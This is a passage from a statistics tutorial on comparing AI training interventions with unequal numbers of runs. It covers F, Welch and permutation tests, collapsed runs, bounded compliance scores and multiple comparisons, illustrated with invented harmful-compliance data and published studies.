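
If three arms have eight, two and two runs, the large arm's variance has a weight of 1/6 in MSB and 7/9 in MSW. Each small arm's variance has a weight of 5/12 in MSB and 1/9 in MSW. When no intervention has an effect and the variances are 1 in the large arm and 9 in the small ones, MSB averages 7.67 and MSW averages 2.78, so MSB is 2.8 times as large on average. If the variances are instead 9 in the large arm and 1 in the small ones, MSB averages 2.33 and MSW averages 7.22, a ratio of 0.32.

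With normal errors, one can also calculate how often the F test would give a p-value below 0.05 by mistake.

| Runs per arm | Variances | $E(MSB)/E(MSW)$ | False positives at $p < 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 1, 9, 9 | 2.8 | 31% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 9, 1, 1 | 0.32 | 0.5% |
| 4, 4, 4 | 1, 9, 9 | 1.0 | 7% |
| 4, 4, 4 | 9, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 9% |

A test that gives a false alarm only 0.5% of the time also misses many real effects. A developer could then drop an intervention that works, or overlook one that makes the model less safe.

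With equal numbers of runs, each arm's variance has weight $1/k$ in both mean squares, so the two have the same average when there is no real effect, even if the variances differ. That is why the last two rows are so much better. But equal averages don't guarantee that the ratio follows the exact F distribution, and the mismatch is worst when a single arm is much noisier than the others.

Increasing the total number of runs helps little, because the problem comes from the ratio of runs between the arms. With 80, 20 and 20 runs and variances of 1, 9 and 9, the false-positive rate is still 24%.

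In simulations of three and five groups, with normal data and variances rising steadily from group to group, a nominal 5% test gave up to 20% false positives when the smallest groups were the noisiest. When the largest groups were the noisiest, the rate fell as low as 1%. With equal group sizes, it stayed between 2.5% and 7.5%, even when the largest variance was nine times the smallest. A variance ratio of 1.5 did not seriously distort the rate in any design, but larger ratios could.

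Real interventions can produce variance ratios larger than that ratio. The standard deviation of failure disclosure was 18.9 points without the drift penalty and 8.9 points with it, a variance ratio of 4.5. If the two means were equal, MSB would average about 2.5 times MSW with three unpenalised and twelve penalised runs, but only 0.43 times MSW with twelve unpenalised and three penalised runs. The usual practice of training many baselines and a few models per intervention therefore risks false positives if the intervention makes training less stable, and is conservative if it makes training more stable.

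### Welch's test on the ten invented runs

Bernard Welch's 1951 test compares several means while allowing each arm its own variance. In *Taking Parametric Assumptions Seriously*, Delacre, Leys and colleagues (2019) compared it with the classical F test and the Brown–Forsythe test, using simulations based on conditions they consider realistic in psychology. They found that unequal variances could severely bias the classical test, and they recommend Welch's test by default.

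Welch's test weights each arm by how precisely the data determine its mean, $w_i = n_i/s_i^2$, where $s_i^2$ is the variance of the arm's own scores. Let $W$ be the sum of the weights and $\tilde y$ the weighted average of the arm means. The test statistic and its second degrees of freedom are

$$F_W = \frac{\sum_i w_i(\bar y_i - \tilde y)^2/(k-1)}{1 + \dfrac{2(k-2)}{k^2-1}\Lambda} \qquad \nu = \frac{k^2-1}{3\Lambda} \qquad \Lambda = \sum_i \frac{(1 - w_i/W)^2}{n_i - 1}$$

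The quantity $\Lambda$ measures how unreliable the weights are, given that the test has to estimate every variance from a handful of runs.

| Arm | Runs | Variance $s_i^2$ | Weight $w_i$ | Part of $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Data filtering | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Extra refusal training | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

The weighted mean is 28.875 and the numerator is 4.61. Dividing the numerator by the correction of 1.26 gives $F_W = 3.67$, with 2 and 2.6 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.17. The classical test gave $F = 4.82$ and a p-value of 0.048.

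The statistic fell only moderately, so most of the change comes from the degrees of freedom. The denominator now has 2.6 instead of seven, which raises the threshold for significance at 0.05 from 4.74 to 11.7. The refusal-training arm contributes three quarters of $\Lambda$ and therefore accounts for most of the lost degrees of freedom. It has only two runs, which give one degree of freedom, and a 95% confidence interval for the arm's standard deviation based on those runs alone would run from 1.3 to 90 percentage points. If the arm had five runs with the same mean and variance, Welch's test would give a p-value of about 0.048.

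The Brown–Forsythe test repairs the mismatch in the expected mean squares more directly. It divides SSB by an estimate of what SSB would average if the means were equal:

$$F^* = \frac{SSB}{\sum_i (1 - n_i/N)\,s_i^2} = \frac{49.6}{2.5 + 2.8 + 6.4} \approx 4.24$$

This test has 2 and about 2.9 degrees of freedom here and gives a p-value of about 0.14. The two-run arm again accounts for most of the uncertainty, because its variance makes up more than half of the denominator.

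### Why neither p-value is simply the right one

If the three recipes are equally noisy, the classical test is correct and makes good use of all ten runs, because the baseline's five scores also help estimate how much the refusal-trained models vary. Welch's test doesn't use the baseline's scores this way, which is sensible only if the recipes' noise levels may differ.

If every arm has the same standard deviation between runs, the chance of an F ratio of 4.82 or more without any difference in means is 0.048. That chance would rise to about 0.12 if refusal training doubled the standard deviation, and fall to about 0.03 if the baseline were the arm with the doubled standard deviation. Which arm varies more matters as much as how much more it varies, because the baseline has five runs and refusal training has two.

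It is hard to tell from the data which of these cases applies. The refusal-training variance of 8 is 1.6 times the baseline's, but a ratio at least that large would occur about 27% of the time if the true variances were equal. The two refusal-training scores would have to be about 9 points apart for their variance to be significantly larger than the baseline's in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. Even if refusal training's true standard deviation were twice the baseline's, the comparison would reach significance only about one time in four. A rule such as "use the F test if the variance ratio is below 1.5" doesn't help, because it refers to the true ratio, which is known in a simulation but not in an experiment with two runs.

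Welch's test has its own weakness in arms this small, because its result depends heavily on a variance estimated from two runs. If the two refusal-trained models had scored 25.5% and 26.5% instead of 24% and 28%, their mean would still be 26%, but their variance would be 0.5 and the arm's weight would rise from 0.25 to 4. Welch's p-value would fall from 0.17 to 0.03, while the classical p-value would fall only from 0.048 to 0.03. If both models had scored exactly 26%, the weight would be infinite and Welch's test could not be computed. The recommendation by Delacre and colleagues is for psychology, where groups seldom have only two members.

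Deciding sensibly whether to pool the variances requires information from outside the experiment. Pooling is reasonable if similar recipes had close standard deviations in earlier runs. It is hard to defend with two runs if the intervention makes training less stable, for example by adding reinforcement learning. A researcher should choose the test before seeing the scores and report how much the result depends on that choice. For the invented example, the researcher could report that the p-value is about 0.05 if refusal training leaves seed noise unchanged and clearly higher if it adds noise. Permutation tests, which reshuffle the arm labels, don't assume a normal distribution, but unequal variances are still a problem for them.

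### Arms with only one run

An arm with only one run adds nothing to SSW or to the degrees of freedom within arms, but it still contributes to SSB. The classical F test can therefore include it as long as another arm has at least two runs. Welch's test can't include it because the test uses each arm's sample variance, which for a single run is zero divided by zero.

Suppose the developer had trained only one of the two refusal-trained models. MSW would be 4.67, with six degrees of freedom, all from the other two arms. If that model had scored 24%, F would be 6.1 and the p-value 0.036, lower than with both runs. If it had scored 28%, F would be 3.4 and the p-value 0.10.

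The F test assumes that the single run is as noisy as runs in the other arms, and uses those arms to estimate its standard deviation, $s$. The standard error of the gap between the single run and the mean of $n$ baseline runs is then $s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$. The 1 under the root comes from the single run's own noise, so adding baseline runs can't bring the standard error below $s$.

The test depends heavily on the assumption that all recipes have the same variance. In a design with five, four and one runs, the single run's variance has a weight of 0.45 in MSB and none in MSW. If its recipe had twice the standard deviation of the others, a test at the 5% level would give about 20% false positives, and nobody could detect the larger standard deviation from a single run.

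Borrowing is easiest to defend when the borrowed runs closely resemble the single one. Marosi and Antal (*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, 2026) studied what happens when developers keep a model from learning a skill by withholding the training data for that skill. In one experiment, they trained small chess models without the moves that answer a check, then restored those moves and measured how much training the models needed to catch up. Two models that had kept 3% of the moves needed a quarter as much training as models that had kept none, and the 95% interval for that ratio was 0.21 to 0.31.

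Two models are too few to give such a narrow interval by themselves. With one degree of freedom, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either way, instead of about two, so the same standard error would have given an interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.8. Marosi and Antal estimated the noise from their much larger set of models that had kept none of the moves. This assumes that the noise is similar in both groups, which is plausible because a little early exposure seems unlikely to change it much, but two models are too few to check that assumption.

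Marosi and Antal also had one arm with a single run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from which they had filtered most of the code in the programming language Rust, then restored the code. The model closed half of its accuracy gap with 2.1% of the data an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Smaller models missing one of three subjects had needed 4.7% on average, and from their spread Marosi and Antal calculated that a further model should fall between 1.9% and 11.9%. The large model's 2.1% is inside that range, so it is no evidence that larger models recover filtered knowledge with relatively less data. A range covering only the uncertainty in the average would be far narrower, and a reader who used it would have mistaken ordinary variation for an effect of model size.

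An estimate of seed noise can also come from shorter runs of the same recipe. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a pretraining change unrelated to safety, in which groups of rows in a network's weight matrices are forced to stay at right angles to each other. With groups of 32 rows, the models had slightly higher loss, meaning they predicted text slightly worse. Hu and colleagues used three seeds at each of three training lengths but only one at the longest.

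| Training length (multiples of a standard budget) | Seeds | Average increase in loss (thousandths) | Standard deviation of the paired differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.19 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.09 | 0.63 |
| 7.69 | 3 | 3.71 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 1 | 2.44 | unknown |

(The standard deviations follow from the published 95% intervals.)

Pooling the three variances gives a standard deviation of 0.75 with six degrees of freedom, which makes the 95% interval for the longest run 2.44 ± 1.8. The interval excludes zero, so it is reasonable to believe that the penalty persists in longer training. The noise seems to shrink as training gets longer, so the pooled standard deviation may be too large for the longest run. For failure disclosure, the spread between runs tripled between step 15 and step 300, so pooling with shorter runs would have underestimated the noise in the longer ones and made it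 easier to mistake noise for a real effect.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* fine-tuned a model on bad advice and measured how often it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The main arms pool three training seeds with 2,100 graded responses, some arms pool two seeds with 1,400, and the remaining fine-tuned arms have 700 responses each, which matches a single seed. The misalignment rate was 27.7% over three seeds after one pass through the training data, and 25.3%, apparently from one run, after two passes. If the two-pass arm has only one run, its seed noise has to be estimated from other arms, which could be misleading.

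To tell whether the second pass made any difference, we need to know the seed noise of a recipe with a similar rate. Two arms in the study qualify, each with three seeds. One is the ordinary fine-tune, and the other is a control that removed a random set of directions from the model's internal activity during training and scored 27.5%. Estimating the variance from these two arms gives four degrees of freedom, and the 2.4-point gap would then be significant only if the standard deviation between seeds were below about 0.75 points.

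The third arm with three seeds removed the directions that the study associates with misaligned personas. All its models scored zero, so its variance is also zero. Including that arm would cut the pooled variance by about a third if the other two were equally noisy, even though scores of zero don't show how much a score near 25% varies. For the single run that combined this removal with two passes and scored 0.024%, an error bar based on noise from models near 27% would instead be much too wide.

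### A rival's checkpoint treated as a fixed number

A common case of an arm with one run is a competitor's published model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, trained guard models, which check whether a request or a response is harmful. Their guards reason internally instead of writing out an explanation first, and so decide 12.6 to 15.7 times as fast as GuardReasoner, an earlier guard that does write one. Liu and colleagues trained each of three model sizes with three seeds and compared the average accuracy with that of the one GuardReasoner checkpoint of the same size. (They measure accuracy by the F1 score, which balances missed harms against false alarms and has no connection with the F ratio.)

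Their t-test treats GuardReasoner's score as a fixed reference, as they state, so the standard error is $s/\sqrt{3}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation between their own three runs. If GuardReasoner's score had independent seed noise of the same size, the standard error would double to $s\sqrt{1 + 1/3}$ and every t would be halved.

| Model size | Gain in F1 (points) | t, rival fixed | p | t, rival equally noisy | p |
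|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.21 | 12.6 | 0.006 | 6.3 | 0.024 |
| 3B | 1.76 | 15.6 | 0.004 | 7.8 | 0.016 |
| 8B | 0.96 | 14.1 | 0.005 | 7.1 | 0.019 |

The published test corrects the p-values for three comparisons, and all three become 0.012. If the rival's results are noisy, the same correction makes all three about 0.048. The improvement remains statistically significant, but only barely at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the 95% interval for the smallest model widens from 0.80–1.62 points to about 0.4–2.0.

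The right version depends on the claim. The fixed reference is appropriate for a company deciding whether to replace the GuardReasoner checkpoint it already uses, because how another GuardReasoner run would have scored doesn't matter to that decision. Someone who wants to know whether the new training method is better than the old one should allow for the old method's seed noise.

There is a complication, because Liu and colleagues started their own runs from the GuardReasoner checkpoints. If a checkpoint was unluckily weak, the new guards may have inherited some of that weakness. Suppose a fraction $\beta$ of the checkpoint's luck, which has variance $\sigma_G^2$, carries over into all three new runs. The variance of the measured gain is then

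$$(1-\beta)^2\sigma_G^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{3}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between the new runs. With $\beta = 1$ the luck cancels and the published test is correct even for a claim about methods, apart from any tendency of the new training to work unusually well on this checkpoint. With $\beta = 0$ and equal variances, t is halved. The three new runs share their starting point, so they can't show where between these values the truth lies. GuardReasoner's own training could also be noisier than the training that followed it, in which case t could shrink by more than half.

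These tests are weak largely because each model size has only two degrees of freedom. The standard deviations at the three sizes are 0.17, 0.20 and 0.12 points, which are close enough to make pooling them attractive. Pooling gives a standard deviation of 0.17 points with six degrees of freedom. All three p-values would then be below 0.003 before correction, even if the rival were equally noisy. Pooling across model sizes therefore makes the evidence much stronger here without any new training.

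### Planned imbalance and lost runs

An imbalance the researcher planned before seeing any scores does no harm beyond what the formulas above describe. A developer may train extra baselines because every comparison uses them, or fewer large models because they cost more. Marosi and Antal trained three to five seeds per size for their smaller models but often only one or two for the largest.

Imbalance that arises during the experiment needs more care. Losing runs for reasons unrelated to the recipe, such as a power failure, reduces precision, but the surviving runs are still a fair sample. They may not be if the intervention made some runs more likely to diverge. A run diverges when its training loss suddenly rises and training doesn't recover.

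If a recipe's runs fail with probability $q$, its long-run average score is $(1-q)\mu_{\text{ok}} + q\mu_{\text{failed}}$. A researcher who drops the failed runs estimates only $\mu_{\text{ok}}$, which shifts the result by $q(\mu_{\text{ok}} - \mu_{\text{failed}})$. For example, if 20% of runs fail, and failed runs comply with 20 percentage points more harmful requests than the others, the recipe would look 4 points safer than it is. More runs wouldn't remove this bias, because the researcher would still drop about a fifth of them.

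Milder selection also distorts the comparison. Suppose an intervention does nothing, the developer trains three models with it, and the least safe one is lost because it also happened to be the least stable. The mean of the remaining two is too low by 0.42 standard deviations on average, or about one percentage point with the noise in the invented example. The two are also closer together than ordinary runs, with a variance that averages only 0.59 of the true value. Selection therefore raises F both by moving the arm's mean and by shrinking MSW.

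A lost run is hard to replace. In one arm of their experiments with 1.3-billion-parameter models, Hu and colleagues lost one of three seeds when it diverged about two thirds of the way through training. The other two had an average loss of 2.2578. Rerunning the lost seed at half the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, gave a loss of 2.2682. Including that value would worsen the arm's average loss by 0.0035.

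But the rerun used a different recipe. In a related arm of the same size, halving the learning rate made the loss worse by 0.020, twice the gap between the rerun and the two surviving runs. The rerun's poor result may therefore be due more to the learning rate than to the seed. The conclusion holds either way, because even the two surviving runs were worse than the reference by 0.074. In other arms the differences were only a few thousandths, so a replaced or missing run could have changed the result. Hu and colleagues mark the arm in their table, give the step at which the seed diverged, and describe the method as unstable at that setting, which is more informative than any single average.

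Some lost runs still provide partial information. When a model had not relearned the withheld skill by the end of its training budget, Marosi and Antal recorded the amount of training it had received as a lower bound on what it needed. In their experiment with country capitals, two 7-billion-parameter models relearned the skill from each of their three latest checkpoints but from none of the three earlier ones. Averaging only the successful runs would underestimate the training needed to relearn the skill. Marosi and Antal treat the recorded values as lower bounds where their statistical method allows it, but omit them from their simpler straight-line fits.

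Harmful-compliance rates have no such natural lower bound. If a diverged run still produced a working model, the researcher can score it like any other. If it produced nothing usable, the report should give the number of runs each arm started and finished, and state that the means describe finished runs only. Rerunning failures is fair if the rule is the same for every arm, but the means still describe only runs that finish. Adding runs also calls for caution, because a researcher who keeps training models in an arm until its average looks good will tend to stop when chance has favored that arm.

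### Why a second factor makes the order matter

In a one-way analysis, there is only one way to calculate SSB, even with unequal numbers of runs, because the intervention is the only factor. If the researcher adds a second factor, such as the base model each run started from, and the design is unbalanced, the sums of squares depend on the order of the terms. Statistical software often warns about this.

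Suppose a developer trains five baselines and five models with data filtering. Four baselines and one filtered model start from base model X, and the rest start from base model Y. Suppose also that every run from X scores 30% and every run from Y scores 26%, so filtering has no effect.

The baselines average 29.2% and the filtered models 26.8%. Entering the intervention into the analysis first gives filtering a sum of squares of 14.4 and leaves 25.6 for the base model. Entering the base model first gives it the entire 40 and leaves zero for filtering. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the first attributes to filtering a difference that arose because filtering was tried mostly on the safer base model.

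If every combination of intervention and base model had the same number of runs, the two factors would not overlap and their order in the analysis would make no difference. When the numbers are unequal, the analysis should account for the base model before calculating the sum of squares for the intervention. R's standard analysis-of-variance function takes the factors in the order the user types them, so anyone who lists the intervention first gets 14.4.

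## Collapsed runs, bounded scores and tests by reshuffling

The F test and Welch's test both assume that the scores of repeated runs follow a bell curve. Training runs can break that assumption because some fail outright and score far from the rest, and because scores close to 0% or 100% have little room to spread on one side.

### Runs that fail outright

The 7.7-point swing in the Greek fine-tuning study came from three seeds of one recipe, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The low run scored 36 on logic questions, while the other two scored 56 and 54. It also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that the recipe fails in perhaps one run out of three and otherwise gives steady results.

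If scores were normally distributed, two out of three would lie this close together, relative to their distance from the third, only about 4% of the time. That supports their suspicion, but they formed it after seeing the scores, and three runs are too few to confirm or reject it. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7, and even that interval assumes a normal distribution.

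Other studies found wider splits. Five runs in one arm trained by Sahu and Pandey chose the right action on 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76% of test screens. The average was 53%, but every run was more than 20 points above or below it. *GRAIN* (2026) reports that Mistral models fine-tuned on medical questions scored about 10% in failed runs and nearly 70% in successful ones. In the failed runs, the training examples pulled the weights in conflicting directions, so the updates almost cancelled out.

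*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) traces the variation between runs to two causes. Some runs get stuck early because gradients vanish before reaching most of the network, which can produce a separate cluster of failed runs. Others fit the training data almost equally well but differ on new data, which can produce an ordinary spread of scores.

In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to pick the software function that fits a user's request. Most of their methods also trained it to imitate a larger model's choices. They count a run as collapsed if its accuracy is below 55%.

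| Training method | Accuracy of each run (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 87.4, 85.6, 75.7, 85.6, 83.8, 77.5 | 82.6 | 4.8 |
| Imitation phased in late | 85.6, 81.1, 83.8, 79.3 | 82.5 | 2.8 |
| Imitation from the start | 81.1, 82.0, 48.7, 31.5, 62.2 | 61.1 | 22.1 |
| Imitation only where the larger model is right | 86.5, 83.8, 0.9 | 57.1 | 48.7 |

The model that scored 0.9% wrote fluent reasoning and then stopped before naming a function. It got a perfect score for consistency across rephrased requests because it failed on all of them in the same way. A safety benchmark could produce a similarly misleading score, since a model that never finishes an answer complies with no harmful requests. Sumit and colleagues therefore recommend reading some of the raw output.

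### What one collapsed run does to F

Collapsed runs shift a recipe's long-run average, as diverged runs do, and they also make its scores far more variable. If a fraction $q$ of runs collapse, which changes their score by $D$, and the other runs have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance over all runs is

$$\sigma^2 + q(1-q)D^2$$

If one run in five collapses by 50 points and $\sigma^2$ is 5, the variance rises from 5 to 405.

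Suppose that, in the ten invented runs, the baseline model with a harmful-compliance rate of 34% had collapsed and scored 84% instead. The baseline mean would rise from 31% to 41%, so data filtering would look 14 points safer instead of 4. But SSW would rise from 36 to 2,336, F would fall from 4.82 to 0.78 and the p-value would rise from 0.048 to 0.50. The apparent benefit is larger, but the evidence for it is much weaker because a single run accounts for 10 of the 14 points.

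A still worse collapse wouldn't make F large. As one score in an arm of $n$ runs moves further and further away, F approaches

$$\frac{(N-k)(N-n)}{(k-1)\,N\,(n-1)}$$

whatever the other scores are. In this design the limit is 0.44 for a collapse in the baseline arm, 1.2 for data filtering and 2.8 for refusal training, all below the significance threshold of 4.74. The exception is an arm with only one run. Its collapse adds nothing to SSW, so F grows without limit and a training failure looks like a huge effect of the intervention.

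Deleting the collapsed baseline run gives an F of 3.73 and a p-value of 0.088. It also changes the question from how safe the recipe's models are to how safe they are when training goes well, which can reverse a ranking. Of the eight methods that Sumit and colleagues ran with several seeds, imitating the larger model only where it is right has the lowest mean, but without its collapsed run it would have the highest, at 85.2%.

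### Scores near 0% or 100%

An intervention that works very well usually makes the scores less variable. Suppose the training seed shifts the log-odds of compliance, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by about the same amount $\tau$ on every prompt. The standard deviation of the compliance rate $p$ is then roughly $p(1-p)\tau$, which is 13 times smaller at 2% than at 50%. If the noise comes instead from independent randomness on each of $n$ prompts, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 3.6 times smaller at 2% than at 50%.

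Sahu and Pandey's results fit this pattern. The standard deviation was 35 points for the skill that averaged 53%, but 6 points for one that averaged 97%. Such a comparison violates the F test's assumption of equal variances, with the consequences already described for arms of unequal size.

A transformation can even out the variances by stretching the scale where scores are squeezed together, if its slope is proportional to one over the standard deviation. This gives the logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, for the first kind of noise and the arcsine transformation, $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, for the second. The table applies both to two invented interventions that each lower harmful compliance by four points.

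| Harmful compliance | Drop in points | Drop in logit | Drop in arcsine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% to 27% | 4 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 5% to 1% | 4 | 1.65 | 0.25 |

On the logit scale, the second effect is more than eight times as large as the first. A logit difference corresponds to multiplying the odds of compliance, here by 0.82 for the first effect and 0.19 for the second. On the arcsine scale, the second effect is almost three times as large, but an arcsine difference has no everyday meaning.

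Taking logits also changes what an average means. Two models with compliance rates of 1% and 9% have an average rate of 5%, but averaging their logits and converting back gives 3.1%. If a developer may release either model, the expected number of harmful answers depends on the 5%.

The logit also fails at exactly 0%, where it is minus infinity. A common fix adds half a response to both the compliant and non-compliant counts, so zero compliant answers out of 440 becomes −6.8. Adding a tenth of a response instead gives −8.4. The choice between the two is arbitrary, but it changes the result by about as much as a drop from 5% to 1% does. The arcsine is finite at 0%, so it needs no such adjustment.

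Transforming the scores makes little difference when they are well away from the ends of the range. The ten invented runs give an F of 4.84 on the logit scale instead of 4.82. Near the ends, a researcher can test on a transformed scale and still report the effect in percentage points. Neither transformation makes the scores normally distributed when they include a cluster of collapsed runs.

### Reshuffling the arm labels

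A permutation test gets its p-value from the scores instead of a theoretical distribution. If the interventions do nothing, each of the ten invented models would have had the same score under any other label, and the real assignment of labels is one of many equally likely assignments.

1. Calculate F for the real labels, which gives 4.82.
2. Keep the ten scores fixed and hand out the five baseline, three data-filtering and two refusal-training labels in every possible way. There are $10!/(5!\,3!\,2!) = 2{,}520$ labelings.
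3. Calculate F for each labeling.
4. Find the share of labelings with an F at least as large as the real one, counting the real one.

Here 141 of the 2,520 labelings qualify, so the p-value is 0.056, slightly above the F test's 0.048. With many more runs, a computer can draw a few thousand labelings at random instead of listing them all.

Reshuffling makes the p-value correct even if the scores don't follow a bell curve, but it doesn't make F any better at detecting an effect when one run has collapsed. With the collapsed baseline run at 84%, 1,263 labelings give an F at least as large as the observed one, and the p-value is again 0.50. Replacing the scores with their ranks before reshuffling would help. That run was already the highest of the ten at 34%, so its rank and the p-value would be the same at 84%. But a rank test ignores how bad the collapse was.

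The number of labelings also limits how small the p-value can get. With three runs in each arm there are 20 labelings, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, even if every run in one arm scores better than every run in the other. With five runs in one arm and three in the other there are 56 labelings, which lowers the limit to 0.018.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, reached this limit when they trained simulated racing cars to avoid barriers. An image model rated the danger in each camera frame, and a "confidence gate" reduced the model's influence on frames where its confidence was low. With three runs per arm, the gate's effect on collisions had a p-value of 0.30. They then extended the gated arm to five runs and reported 0.018, the smallest p-value possible with those run counts.

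That result is weaker than it looks, because the smallest possible p-value requires every gated run to have a lower collision cost than every ungated run, and the per-run costs in the appendix overlap. The worst gated run had a collision cost of 32.6, and the best ungated run had one of 29.8. Two of the 56 labelings, counting the real one, favor gating at least this strongly, so the p-value is 2/56, or 0.036.

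Testing again after a disappointing first result also makes a false positive more likely. Accepting a p-value of 0.05 or less at either stage gives a false-positive rate of up to 1/20 + 2/56, or 8.6%. Tetteh and Fleming also recalibrated the gate between the two tests, so the five runs belong to a somewhat different intervention. The gate may well work, but a fair test would need a new set of runs, with the number fixed in advance.

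### When reshuffling misleads

A permutation test assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would make no difference if the interventions had no effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared six runs trained only on reasoning examples with nine that had a second training phase on other material. The first group averaged 6.9 points higher, with a permutation p-value of 0.0008. But the runs also used different versions of the training data. Reshuffling only among runs with the same version left 16 possible labelings, and the p-value rose to 0.125.

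Unequal variances also break exchangeability, even when the means are equal. *Asymptotic symmetry and group invariance for randomization* (2022) simulated groups of 200 and 100 with the same mean but 16 times the variance in the smaller group. The permutation test gave too many false positives. It would give too few if the larger group had the larger variance.

With few runs, a reshuffling test can give far too many false positives. Suppose five baseline runs all score almost exactly 30%, while two refusal-trained runs average 30% in the long run but vary widely. There are 21 ways to choose which two runs get the refusal-training label. Whenever both refusal-trained runs land on the same side of 30%, the real labeling gives the largest difference in group means of all 21, so the two-sided p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. This happens half the time, so the false positive rate is 50% instead of the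 intended 5%.

The usual remedy is to base the permutation test on Welch's statistic, which allows each arm its own variance, instead of F or the plain difference in means. With many runs per arm, this makes the test approximately correct even if the variances differ. Hahn, Konietschke and Salmaso (2013), in *A comparison of efficient permutation tests for unbalanced ANOVA*, tested a statistic of this kind on experiments with two factors and groups of 5, 7, 10 and 15. The test still gave somewhat too many false positives when the smallest groups were the noisiest.

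The remedy doesn't help in the example with five quiet runs and two noisy ones. Welch's statistic is also largest for the real labeling whenever the two noisy runs land on the same side, so the false-positive rate stays at 50%. The ordinary Welch's test handles this case because it has only about one degree of freedom, so a difference must reach 12.7 standard errors to count as significant.

Reshuffling can also leave Welch's statistic undefined. In 56 of the 2,520 labelings of the ten invented runs, the refusal-training arm gets the two models that scored 28%, so that arm's variance is zero.

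*Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) proposes a stricter rule for normal data. At its strictest, the rule rejects only if the real labeling gives the largest difference of all. The paper proves an upper limit on the rule's false-positive rate that holds however much the variances differ, but the limit depends on the number of runs. The real remedy is more runs in the noisy arm, because in the extreme example a one-sided test would still give a false positive one time in four with two noisy runs, compared with one time in 32 with five.

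### Reporting how often runs collapse

*Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) criticises describing instability only by the standard deviation of the scores. If failed runs form a separate cluster, even the mean and standard deviation together can describe a model that no run produces. In that case, the report should list every run's score and give the collapse rate as a separate outcome, as Sumit and colleagues do.

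If the developer would notice a collapse before release, they can discard the model and train again. The collapse rate then shows how often they would have to retrain, and the mean of the successful runs describes what users get. If a collapse could go unnoticed, as with a model that passes a safety benchmark by never finishing an answer, the mean over all runs matters more.

The researcher should define a collapse before seeing the scores. With a cutoff of 65% instead of 55%, imitation from the start would have three collapses in five runs instead of two, and another method would have one in four runs instead of none.

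Collapse rates estimated from a few runs are very imprecise. The first and third rows of the table above show two collapses in five runs and none in six, a difference with a one-sided p-value of 0.18. If a recipe collapses in between a fifth and a third of its runs, there is a 20 to 41% chance that none of four runs will collapse.

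## From an overall difference to a claim about one intervention

A significant F ratio doesn't identify which arm differs, so a developer who wants to say that data filtering made the models safer has to compare filtering with the baseline. Each additional comparison increases the chance of mistaking seed noise for an effect.

### Three pairs from the ten invented runs

The t statistic for comparing two arms is the difference between their means divided by the standard error of that difference. Every comparison uses MSW as its noise estimate, so each has all seven degrees of freedom.

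| Comparison (invented data) | Gap (points) | Standard error | t | p as the only test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and data filtering | 4 | 1.66 | 2.42 | 0.046 |
| Baseline and refusal training | 5 | 1.90 | 2.64 | 0.034 |
| Filtering and refusal training | 1 | 2.07 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

A single planned comparison is significant at 0.05 if t exceeds 2.36, and both interventions pass that threshold. But if no intervention works, a developer who makes all three comparisons this way will find at least one significant difference in about 11% of experiments.

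The Tukey–Kramer test keeps that rate at or below 5%. Its threshold comes from the distribution of the studentized range, which is the distance between the highest and lowest of several means, measured in standard errors. JMP's *All Pairs, Tukey HSD* (2021) gives the threshold as a percentile of that distribution divided by √2. With three arms and seven degrees of freedom, the 95th percentile is 4.165, so the threshold is 4.165/√2, or 2.95, which neither intervention reaches.

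The overall test therefore finds a difference, but no pair of arms does. GraphPad, which makes statistical software, assures its users that this is not a bug. The F test responds to any pattern among the means, including patterns that involve more than two arms. Statisticians describe such patterns with contrasts, which are sets of weights $c_i$ that add up to zero. Gonzalez (2023), in *Lecture Notes #3*, explains that contrasts test more focused hypotheses than the overall F test does. The estimate and its standard error are

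$$L = \sum_i c_i\,\bar y_i \qquad\qquad \operatorname{SE}(L) = \sqrt{MSW \sum_i \frac{c_i^2}{n_i}}$$

The weights 1, −½ and −½ compare the baseline with the average of the two interventions. The difference is 4.5 points with a standard error of 1.45, so t is 3.11. Scheffé's test allows a researcher to search through every possible contrast, so it uses a stricter threshold, $\sqrt{(k-1)F_{\text{crit}}} = \sqrt{2 \times 4.74} = 3.08$. The F test is significant exactly when at least one contrast passes this threshold, and this one does. The invented data are therefore evidence that models with an intervention comply less than baseline models on average, but not that filtering in particular reduces compliance.

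With exactly three arms, a more lenient rule also keeps false positives at 5%. The developer does the F test first and, only if it is significant, compares the pairs using the ordinary threshold of 2.36. If all three arms are equal, the F test is significant only 5% of the time, so the developer rarely gets to the pairwise tests. If one arm differs, only one pair of equal arms can produce a false positive. Under this rule, the developer can credit both interventions with an effect. The rule fails with four or more arms, because one arm that differs can make F significant, and the developer then runs uncorrected tests among the others.

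So one legitimate method credits filtering and another doesn't, and here too the developer has to choose before seeing the scores.

### Comparing each intervention with the baseline

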